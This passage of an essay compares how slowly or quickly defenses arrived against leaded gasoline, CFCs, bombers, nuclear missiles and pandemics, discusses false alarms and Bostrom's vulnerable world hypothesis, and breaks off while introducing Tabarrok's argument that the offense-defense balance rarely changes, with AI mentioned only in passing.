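Gasoline often ignited too soon in early car engines, making them "knock" and lose power. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead would stop the knocking, at a cost of about a penny a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, calculated that GM could earn about $36 million a year from the additive, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on the companies' internal papers.

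Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhaust would probably hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about this, Midgley replied that GM had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. The following year GM, DuPont and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising.

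The first victims were the workers who made the additive. In late October 1924, men at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began hallucinating and became violent, and five died within a week. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, count at least 11 deaths at three plants, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19. At a press conference, Midgley poured the additive over his hands and sniffed it for a minute to show that brief contact was harmless, and he blamed the workers for not following instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

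The Surgeon General held a hearing on leaded gasoline in Washington on 20 May 1925, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that a company can control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the industry should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. He was putting the burden of proof on the doctors, who had almost no data on a product that had been on sale for two years.

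A committee of medical experts then had about seven months to study 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that the research "must not be allowed to lapse", but the government let it lapse for 40 years. The committee relied on a test by Ethyl in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, so one member's estimate of the lead in street air was far too low.

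Safer ways to prevent knocking already existed. Kovarik reports that gasoline with 10% to 20% ethyl alcohol worked as well as leaded gasoline, and that about two dozen other countries were routinely using alcohol blends by 1925. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a 30% alcohol blend and praised how cleanly it burned, but in April 1925 he told chemists that lead was the only material available to prevent knocking.

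Alcohol may have been more expensive, but estimates of its cost varied widely. Midgley put the price of alcohol from farm waste at $2 a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company told a member of the expert committee that producers could make alcohol for 10 to 20 cents a gallon. The alcohol in a gallon of 10% blend would have cost 20 cents by Midgley's figure but only 1 or 2 cents by Ford's. Profit was probably a bigger obstacle, because any distiller could make alcohol, whereas Ethyl controlled the lead additive.

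### Forty years of company research

From 1925 the main authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who ran a laboratory in Cincinnati funded by Ethyl, DuPont and GM. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, whom he classed as unexposed. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a natural part of the human body and harmless in small amounts. When critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village. He found lead in them too and took this as confirmation.

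Kehoe's work set the official threshold for lead poisoning at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood in adults and 60 in children. The Federal Trade Commission also sided with Ethyl, ordering competitors in 1936 to stop telling customers that Ethyl's gasoline was dangerous.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found Kehoe's mistake through his work on the age of the Earth, which he was calculating from the lead that forms as uranium decays. His samples kept picking up extra lead from the air, his clothes and his hair. After learning to keep it out, he measured lead in Greenland ice, deep-sea fish and ancient mummies. He and his colleagues concluded that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe had never had an unexposed group for comparison, because by then everyone on Earth had been exposed.

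Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some of his university's trustees wanted him fired. But he testified before the Senate in 1966, and in the 1970s the government began paying for independent studies.

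### The phase-out, and what the delay cost

American regulators might have taken even longer to act on leaded gasoline if lead had not ruined catalytic converters as well as harming people. GM planned to use the converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut three other pollutants by 90%. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it had little reason to keep lead in gasoline.

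The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a separate limit to protect health, in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. In 1973, it ordered refiners to start reducing lead. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won in 1974, but lost on appeal two years later, when the court ruled that the agency could act before anyone had proved actual harm. The average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973, and from January 1986 the limit was 0.1 grams. A complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

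As the United States phased out leaded gasoline, average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, although limits on lead in paint and food cans also contributed. Other countries took longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, ran out in July 2021. Less than 20 years earlier, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). Many small propeller planes still burn leaded gasoline.

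Lead's effect on children's IQ suggests how much harm the delay did. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the baby teeth of more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead had IQs about 5 points lower on average. The industry called this small. But IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so lowering everyone's score by 5 points raises the share of people below 70 from 2.3% to 4.8% and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1.0%.

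In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues used a model to estimate that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person. Some of that lead came from sources other than gasoline.

The United Nations Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out of leaded gasoline with preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths and saving $2.44 trillion a year. East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces the dollar figure to a single 2010 study, so it is a rough guide at best. The World Bank also estimates a large benefit, with health savings worth more than ten times the cost of switching to unleaded.

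People did respond to leaded gasoline, and the response worked, but it was forced and late. Someone born in the year of Clark's warning was 64 when the American limit fell to 0.1 grams, and 99 when Algeria stopped using leaded gasoline. Whether the delay was bearable depends on whose losses count. The American economy grew throughout, which is why the case can look like a success in hindsight, but the children's IQ losses are mostly permanent. Patterson, Needleman and the EPA deserve the praise more than "society" does, because much of society was paying for, publishing or enforcing the opposite view.

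### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also invented CFCs, in 1928. At first they made people safer by replacing refrigerator gases that could poison a family or catch fire. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners.

CFCs are so stable that they can drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen next. Ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC, and the chlorine attacks ozone in two steps:

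$$\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_3}\rightarrow\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO}+\mathrm{O}\rightarrow\mathrm{Cl}+\mathrm{O_2}$$

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to a lone oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way before something else removes it.

Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. The household-products company SC Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975, and the United States banned them from most sprays in 1978. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back to roughly its 1974 level.

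In May 1985 three British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Nobody had predicted a hole; models had forecast a slow loss of a few percent, and left out the reactions on polar ice clouds that make chlorine destructive there. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

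On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Scientists had not yet firmly established what caused the ozone hole. Later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Every country has ratified the treaty. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a UN estimate that action since 1987 will have prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

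The ozone layer is recovering slowly because some CFCs last for about a century. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, cites the 2022 scientific assessment's projection that ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The level of ozone-destroying chemicals over the Antarctic has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared.

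The 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). The hole varies a lot from year to year because of weather, so the long-term trend is better evidence than any single season.

The 2066 date may be too optimistic. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that recovery could take up to ten years longer, because of space debris and leaks of chemicals that factories are still allowed to use as ingredients for other products. A new assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

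Scientists may also find it harder to notice problems. The WMO warned in September that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Scientists have already caught one serious violation through monitoring. In 2018, researchers noticed that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after the discovery.

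### Why the response to CFCs was faster

| | Leaded gasoline | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First working defense | Alcohol blends, before 1922 | Spray-can bans, from 1978 |
| Defense in wide use | 1986 (US), 2021 (last country) | 1996 (rich countries), 2010 (the rest) |
| Harm begins to fall | Late 1970s (US) | About 2000 |
| Lag | 64 to 99 years | 22 to 36 years |

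Having few producers can help or hinder efforts to control a harmful product. Negotiating with a few companies is certainly easier than changing the habits of millions of consumers, and people often attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol to the small number of companies that made CFCs. Leaded gasoline had even fewer producers, since for decades Ethyl was the only American seller of the additive, and that concentration made it easier for the industry to control the research.

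DuPont took part in both cases, so the character of the companies doesn't explain much either. It helped found Ethyl and sued to keep lead in gasoline. It also made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and spent years disputing the evidence against them, but announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them.

The difference was probably what DuPont stood to lose. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements. These cost more, so few customers would buy them unless a law took CFCs off the market. DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely. The obvious substitute for lead was alcohol, which other companies could sell. Needleman recalled a DuPont scientist telling him over dinner that the company's economists expected gasoline sales to level off, so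 a safer additive wasn't worth $100 million of research.

Ozone research was also more independent than lead research had been. Government agencies and universities began testing Molina and Rowland's theory almost at once, so no company scientist could dominate the subject as Kehoe had with lead. The ozone hole then gave them a dramatic result that anyone could see on a map, whereas lead lowered each child's test scores by only a few points, too little for a parent to notice.

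Olson and Rejeski (2018), in *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy*, count ozone depletion among the few environmental threats that emerged fairly quickly. The contrast with lead fits poorly with Scott Adams's law that people fix the disasters they see coming slowly. Lead was a much slower disaster, with decades of warning, yet people took far longer to deal with it.

Binding rules made the biggest difference once governments had decided to act. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a company couldn't escape the limits by moving abroad. Rich countries also paid to convert factories in poorer ones. A treaty was more necessary for CFCs than for lead, because a country that gives up CFCs alone gets little protection, while one that bans leaded gasoline cleans its own air. Yet without a comparable treaty or fund, dozens of countries kept selling leaded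 gasoline long after the United States had nearly eliminated it.

### Are most warnings true?

If regulators had banned leaded gasoline in 1925, they would have acted on a warning that nobody had yet proved. Whether regulators should generally act on such warnings depends on how often the warnings turn out to be false.

The European Environment Agency has published two large collections of case studies on such harms. The first, in 2001, covered 14 hazards, including asbestos and CFCs. For each, the editors asked when the first credible warning came and how the authorities responded. They concluded that authorities had often ignored even "loud and late" warnings. *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes the collection's preface, which suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. The history of lead fits that description well.

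However, the editors chose hazards that had turned out to be real, so their list can show how delays happen but not how often a new warning is correct. They had invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution, and said that no suitable examples emerged.

In the second collection, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill this gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They gathered 88 cases that somebody had called overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists now had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk didn't exist. Four cases met both conditions.

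| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

Supporters of precaution judged these cases but didn't choose them. Most came from a few books, several by critics trying to show that regulators overreact. Almost a third of the examples, including ozone depletion, were real dangers, which is embarrassing for those critics.

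Four is still too low a count of false warnings. The Scientific Alliance, in a hostile review published by Cambridge Network, objected that the definition excludes any scare that didn't lead to regulation. That exclusion makes sense for measuring overregulation, but it leaves out the MMR scare, which was false and did harm because frightened parents left their children unvaccinated. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false and setting aside the 32 unsettled cases raises the share of false warnings from 4 in 88 (5%) to 15 in 56 (27%). That is probably a little high, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

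The unsettled cases could change the result even more. Proving that something is harmless takes a long time, so a false alarm can stay classed as unsettled for decades. For instance, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found only in 2024 that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

They go too far in concluding that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that regulators missed. They counted only alleged false alarms, and the missed dangers come from a separate list of cases that the agency chose because regulators had missed them. The same selection effect distorts most historical evidence about defenses. A fair comparison would start with all the warnings from some period, before anyone knew which were true. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to this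 by judging warnings from 1948 to 1971 with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He also points out that acting on a false warning wastes money and makes people less likely to believe regulators next time.

The four confirmed false alarms also did harm, though much less than leaded gasoline. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It spent over $100 million on the program and probably about as much again on lawsuits and compensation. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and they suspended the program.

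Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can correct a false alarm quickly. The swine flu program fits this, since it lasted only a few months, but correction took much longer in the other cases. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and approved no new foods for irradiation until the 1980s, although irradiation kills the bacteria that cause food poisoning. Saccharin carried a cancer warning from 1977 until 2000.

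## Nuclear weapons and pandemics: when the first blow is too large to learn from

Leaded gasoline did its harm slowly enough for Patterson and Needleman to measure it and for governments to act on what they found. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone had learned much from it. Defenses against threats like these have to be ready before the main blow, and they can be, as Britain's radar was.

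### The bomber and the radar chain

On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, then between terms as prime minister, told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing (speech reproduced in CSIS's *A Fear for the Future*, 2020). He expected enemy aircraft to hit any town within their range in the first five minutes of a war. He argued that "the bomber will always get through" because fighters would have too much sky to search. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Threat*, he was right at the time, because nobody yet had an effective defense.

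The main problem was the lack of warning time. Fighters needed many minutes to climb to a bomber's height, but the best detectors, concrete dishes that picked up engine noise, gave only a few minutes' notice. In late 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard to look for something better. The ministry also asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio researcher, whether a death ray was feasible. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it wasn't, but that an aircraft should reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. On 26 February 1935 the two men used a BBC transmitter to detect a bomber about eight miles away.

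A year later an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, whether new defenses had disproved his famous claim. Hansard's *Air Defence* records him replying that "valuable progress has been made" but declining to describe it. When war came in September 1939, about 20 radar stations were operating along the coast. They reported by telephone to control rooms, which sent fighters to intercept the raids, and in the summer of 1940 the German air force failed to defeat those fighters.

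The defense came eight years after Baldwin's warning and 25 years after the first German air raids on Britain in 1915. It was timely, but the government had organized and paid for all of it. It also failed to prevent a lot of harm. Early radar was much less useful at night, and German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians during the war's first two years.

Even by day, most bombers on any given raid got through. Fighters didn't have to stop them all, because an air force that loses 10% of its bombers on every raid has only 35% left after ten raids. A defense that stopped only 10% of nuclear missiles would be almost worthless.

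### Hitting a warhead in space

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that one nuclear warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. The United States has spent more than $400 billion since 1957 trying to stop ballistic missiles, but the report concludes that no system has yet proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles. The report considered only an attack by one or ten North Korean missiles, which is much easier to stop than a Russian or Chinese one.

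An ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in about a minute. The only system that defends the whole continental United States, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, tries to hit the warhead while it is coasting. Each of its 44 interceptors releases a "kill vehicle" that steers into the warhead's path and destroys it by collision.

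The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999 (55%), under favorable conditions. Only two tests used targets with ICBM range, and planners timed every successful test so that the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, reported 92 hits in 112 attempts as of 2021, but most of those were against shorter-range missiles.

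Because one interceptor is unreliable, the military would fire four or five at each target. Suppose it fires four, each has a 55% chance of success, and the results are independent. All four miss with probability $0.45^4\approx0.041$, so the chance of stopping all of $n$ warheads is

$$P(n)=(1-0.45^4)^n\approx0.959^n.$$

| Warheads | Interceptors fired | Chance of stopping all of them | Average number that get through |
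|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 40 | 66% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 400 | 1.5% | 4.1 |

Stopping ten warheads would use up nearly the whole stock of interceptors and still leave a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city. To have a 99% chance of stopping all the warheads in an attack of 100, the defense would have to fire 12 interceptors at each, or 1,200 in total.

Assuming that interceptors fail independently is optimistic, because they share designs and sensors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a common flaw makes every interceptor miss, and that otherwise each succeeds 69% of the time, which keeps the average at 55%. Four interceptors then stop a single warhead 79% of the time instead of 96%. Firing 40 would raise this only to 80%, because the common flaw would still make them all miss 20% of the time.

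Decoys can cause this kind of shared failure. In space there is no air to slow light objects, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can put the warhead in a balloon too and release empty ones beside it. If the defense can't tell them apart, it has to shoot at everything, and one warhead with ten convincing decoys would use up all 44 interceptors. In past tests, the decoys were deliberately much brighter or dimmer than the target, and the engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. An attacker could also set off a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere to blind the radars.

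The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, is more favorable. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)* says the system has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. However, it lists no live test of a homeland interceptor in fiscal year 2025, and it warns that adversaries are developing new threats faster than the military can build realistic targets. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Marc Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, described the current defense as "very limited" and designed for a small North Korean attack.

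Defenses against ordinary missiles work much better, but mainly because some missiles can get through without causing a disaster. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, about 60 of its ballistic missiles flew on toward their targets, and Israeli and American defenses stopped an estimated 60% to 80% of them. About ten hit air bases and a radar site and did little damage. The American Physical Society points out that it would have been a catastrophe if one of those ten had carried a nuclear weapon to a city.

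Interceptors in orbit could attack an ICBM before it released any decoys. But they would keep moving, so only a few would be in range at any moment. The physicists calculate that stopping one of North Korea's newer solid-fuel missiles would require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten launched together would require about 16,000. Each missile the attacker adds to a simultaneous launch would therefore require the defender to add about 1,600 interceptors.

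The United States is still trying to build a shield against nuclear missiles. President Trump has said that his Golden Dome will block "very close to 100%" of threats, according to Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026). The program's aims are narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the general in charge is prioritizing surprise attacks on the country's leaders and attacks by rogue states. A first stage is due by 2028 and a second by 2035. The general puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that a shield against every kind of missile attack would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a replacement for today's interceptors should have its first flight test in 2029, 84 years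 after Hiroshima.

### Deterrence instead of a shield

Since nobody could stop the missiles, governments tried *deterrence*, which means persuading an enemy not to attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh anything the attack could gain. It works best when each side's weapons can survive a surprise attack, because then neither side gains by shooting first. By the mid-1960s, submarines that an enemy couldn't find had made such survival possible.

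A missile shield can undermine deterrence. If one country thinks it could destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and intercept the rest, striking first becomes more tempting. The enemy can respond by building more missiles. For this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to keep their defenses small. The United States withdrew in 2002, and Russia has since announced several weapons designed to get past American defenses. Berkowitz argues instead that a shield strengthens deterrence, because an enemy is less likely to attack if it expects the attack to fail.

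Other treaties slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. Nine have them now, and the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. This achievement took years of negotiation and inspection.

Deterrence is a countermeasure in the sense that it makes an attack less likely. But it does nothing to protect people if it fails, and it relies on leaders and officers getting accurate information and staying calm. They have come close to failing several times:

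- In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.
- In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. They didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
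- In November 1979 a training exercise got into the live American warning system, which showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing.
- In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

### Skill or luck?

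The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the long nuclear peace had lasted because leaders become very careful when they know a war would destroy their own country. Scott Sagan, who debated him for years, studied American nuclear accidents and found that large organizations made mistakes their own safety rules had not anticipated. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary during the Cuban crisis, said long afterwards that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

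The near misses could be evidence of either skill or luck. In each, something went badly wrong before a person or device stopped it. Checking a second sensor, as the Americans did in 1979, took skill and would probably work again. Petrov's decision depended more on his own judgment, and another officer might have reported the false alarm as a real attack.

The absence of nuclear war doesn't settle the matter either. The world has had at least two nuclear powers since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the probability of getting through those 77 years without one would be 93%. At 1% a year it would be 46%, and at 3% a year about 10%. So the record is moderate evidence against a risk as high as 3%, but it hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 1%, although a country should act very differently in the two cases. (People can also only look back on a record that they survived.)

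Even a small annual risk adds up. At 1% a year, the chance of a war within 200 years is 87%. Bertrand Russell made this point to the House of Lords in 1945. The wiki entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes his speech: "It is not enough to make war rare".

### A vaccine in 326 days

COVID-19 did great damage, but societies could still respond. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps, took about four years.

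Much of the work on the vaccine was done before 2020. The vaccine uses messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to get the patient's cells to make the spike on the virus's surface. The immune system then learns to recognize the spike. Researchers first got mice to make proteins from injected RNA in 1990. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman found a way to stop the RNA from setting off harmful inflammation. Others developed the tiny fat droplets that carry it into cells. By 2017, scientists studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had worked out how to hold the spike in the right shape.

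Governments also paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The trials were quick partly because the virus was widespread. Pfizer needed 170 infections among about 43,000 volunteers to show that its vaccine was 95% effective, and those infections would have taken much longer to accumulate if the disease had been rare.

Governments had reported about 1.5 million COVID-19 deaths by the day of the British authorization. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million deaths by the end of 2021, most of them in 2021, when vaccines existed but many people couldn't get or didn't want one. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

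Estimates of the lives saved vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated in 2022 that vaccines prevented between 14.4 and 19.8 million deaths in their first year. In 2025 John Ioannidis and colleagues put the figure at about 2.5 million through 2024, using more conservative assumptions about how deadly the infection was and how well the vaccines worked. Even by the lower estimate, the vaccines were one of the most successful emergency defenses ever built.

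In 2021 the G7 countries set a goal of having vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of the next pandemic threat. One modeling study estimates that a COVID-19 vaccine on that schedule would have prevented more than eight million additional deaths. But the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding has fallen, most steeply for treatments, and the United States has closed programs for next-generation vaccines and antiviral drugs. Countries adopted a global pandemic agreement in May 2025, but were still negotiating its rules on sharing samples and benefits when the report came out. Few people want to pay for a defense against a disease that doesn't exist yet, and interest fades in the years after a pandemic.

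A 100-day vaccine also wouldn't be enough by itself. In early 2020, infections in parts of Europe were doubling about every three days. At that rate, 100 days is 33 doublings, enough to turn one case into more than eight billion. For the vaccine to arrive in time, people would have to slow the spread in other ways, such as isolating the sick and avoiding crowds.

### Bostrom's urn

The world was fortunate that COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the people it infected and that nuclear bombs are very hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black one through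 luck rather than care.

His main example starts with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Among billions of people, a few would have wanted to destroy a city, and no treaty between states would have stopped them.

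The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no institution can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now more than 1.2 billion people, or a halving of the world economy for over a decade.

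Besides making bombs easy to build, a technology could reward a government for striking first, or lead millions of people to do slightly harmful things that add up to a disaster, as a much worse version of global warming would. It could also cause a disaster by accident. Before the first nuclear test, physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

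He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim it is true. If it is true, he sees limited promise in halting research or changing people's motives. That leaves far more effective policing, possibly with constant surveillance of everyone, and stronger global government.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world toward easy mass destruction, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. A state that could watch everybody might itself become the catastrophe, and would be very hard to remove. The benefits of such surveillance also depend on a threat that may never appear.

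The hypothesis also has the same weakness as Adams's law. It sets no date, so however long civilization survives, a believer can say that the black ball is still in the urn. The urn is also a slightly misleading picture, because an invention's danger depends on what people have already invented. For example, a new virus is less of a threat to a world that can make vaccines quickly. Bostrom allows for this by saying that protective technology can close a vulnerability, so the order of inventions matters. The hypothesis is weak as a forecast, but it does expose a gap in the optimists' argument, because a long run of white and gray balls can't show that there are no black ones.

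### The price of a lesson

Most of the successful defenses in earlier cases came from trial and error. Graham looked at the spam that got through and adjusted his filter, and engineers studied crashed airliners. The harm done while learning this way is roughly the number of failures people need to learn from, multiplied by the damage each one does. Suppose a defense takes 20 failures to get right. With spam, those failures waste a minute of someone's time. With airliners carrying 150 people, they kill 3,000. With nuclear warheads that each kill a million people, they kill 20 million, and the survivors may no longer have the factories or the government they need to use what they have learned.

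People can sometimes learn from near misses instead of catastrophes, as they did with nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and American engineers built stronger safety devices into later bombs. Tests can also substitute for experience, but only if they are frequent and realistic. The US Navy test-fires its Trident missile about five times a year, whereas the interceptors have been tested less than once a year on average, at $200 million to $300 million per test. Even realistic tests can't include a decoy that the enemy has kept secret.

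If AI improves gradually, as LeCun expects, early failures will be small enough to learn from, and his rule about countermeasures is much more likely to hold. But gradual improvement is a forecast about AI, and the history of countermeasures can't confirm it.

The COVID-19 vaccine owed a lot to earlier, much smaller outbreaks of two other coronaviruses. SARS and MERS had killed about 1,600 people between them by the end of 2019, and they gave scientists a reason to study the spike protein years before they urgently needed to. A new pathogen, whether natural or designed with the help of AI, might not have a relative that causes a smaller outbreak first.

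## Whether the overall record shows a tendency toward balance

A handful of cases can't show how often defenses succeed, because the answer depends on which cases are chosen. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) tried to avoid this by looking at totals. He begins with an imagined argument in which a pessimist warns that AI will help anyone make a bioweapon, and Yann LeCun replies that his good AI will stop the rogue one. Tabarrok thinks most people in this debate rely on intuition about whether a technology will favor attackers over defenders. He argues that history gives little reason to expect a large shift either way.

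### Tabarrok's evidence

| Area | What changed | What did not, according to Tabarrok |
|---|---|---|
| War | Weapons, from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft | Deaths per person, which show no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013 |
| Computers | Computing power became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s | Cyberattacks still don't endanger a large share of the online economy |
| Biology | Sequencing a human genome became about a million times cheaper | Biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or damaging |

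His argument has four steps:

1. A large change in the offense-defense balance would cause a large change in the amount of harm.
2. Technology has changed enormously in these areas, but the harm has no clear trend.
3. The balance must therefore be stable, even through technological revolutions.
4. Anyone who expects AI to upset it needs strong evidence.

Tabarrok expects AI to bring large changes, more like the industrial revolution than like small terrorist groups gaining the power to destroy countries. He allows that AI might be completely different from earlier technologies, or that some threshold may lie ahead. His figures are mostly reasonable. The weakest step in his argument is the assumption that the amount of harm measures the balance between offense and defense.

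### What war deaths measure

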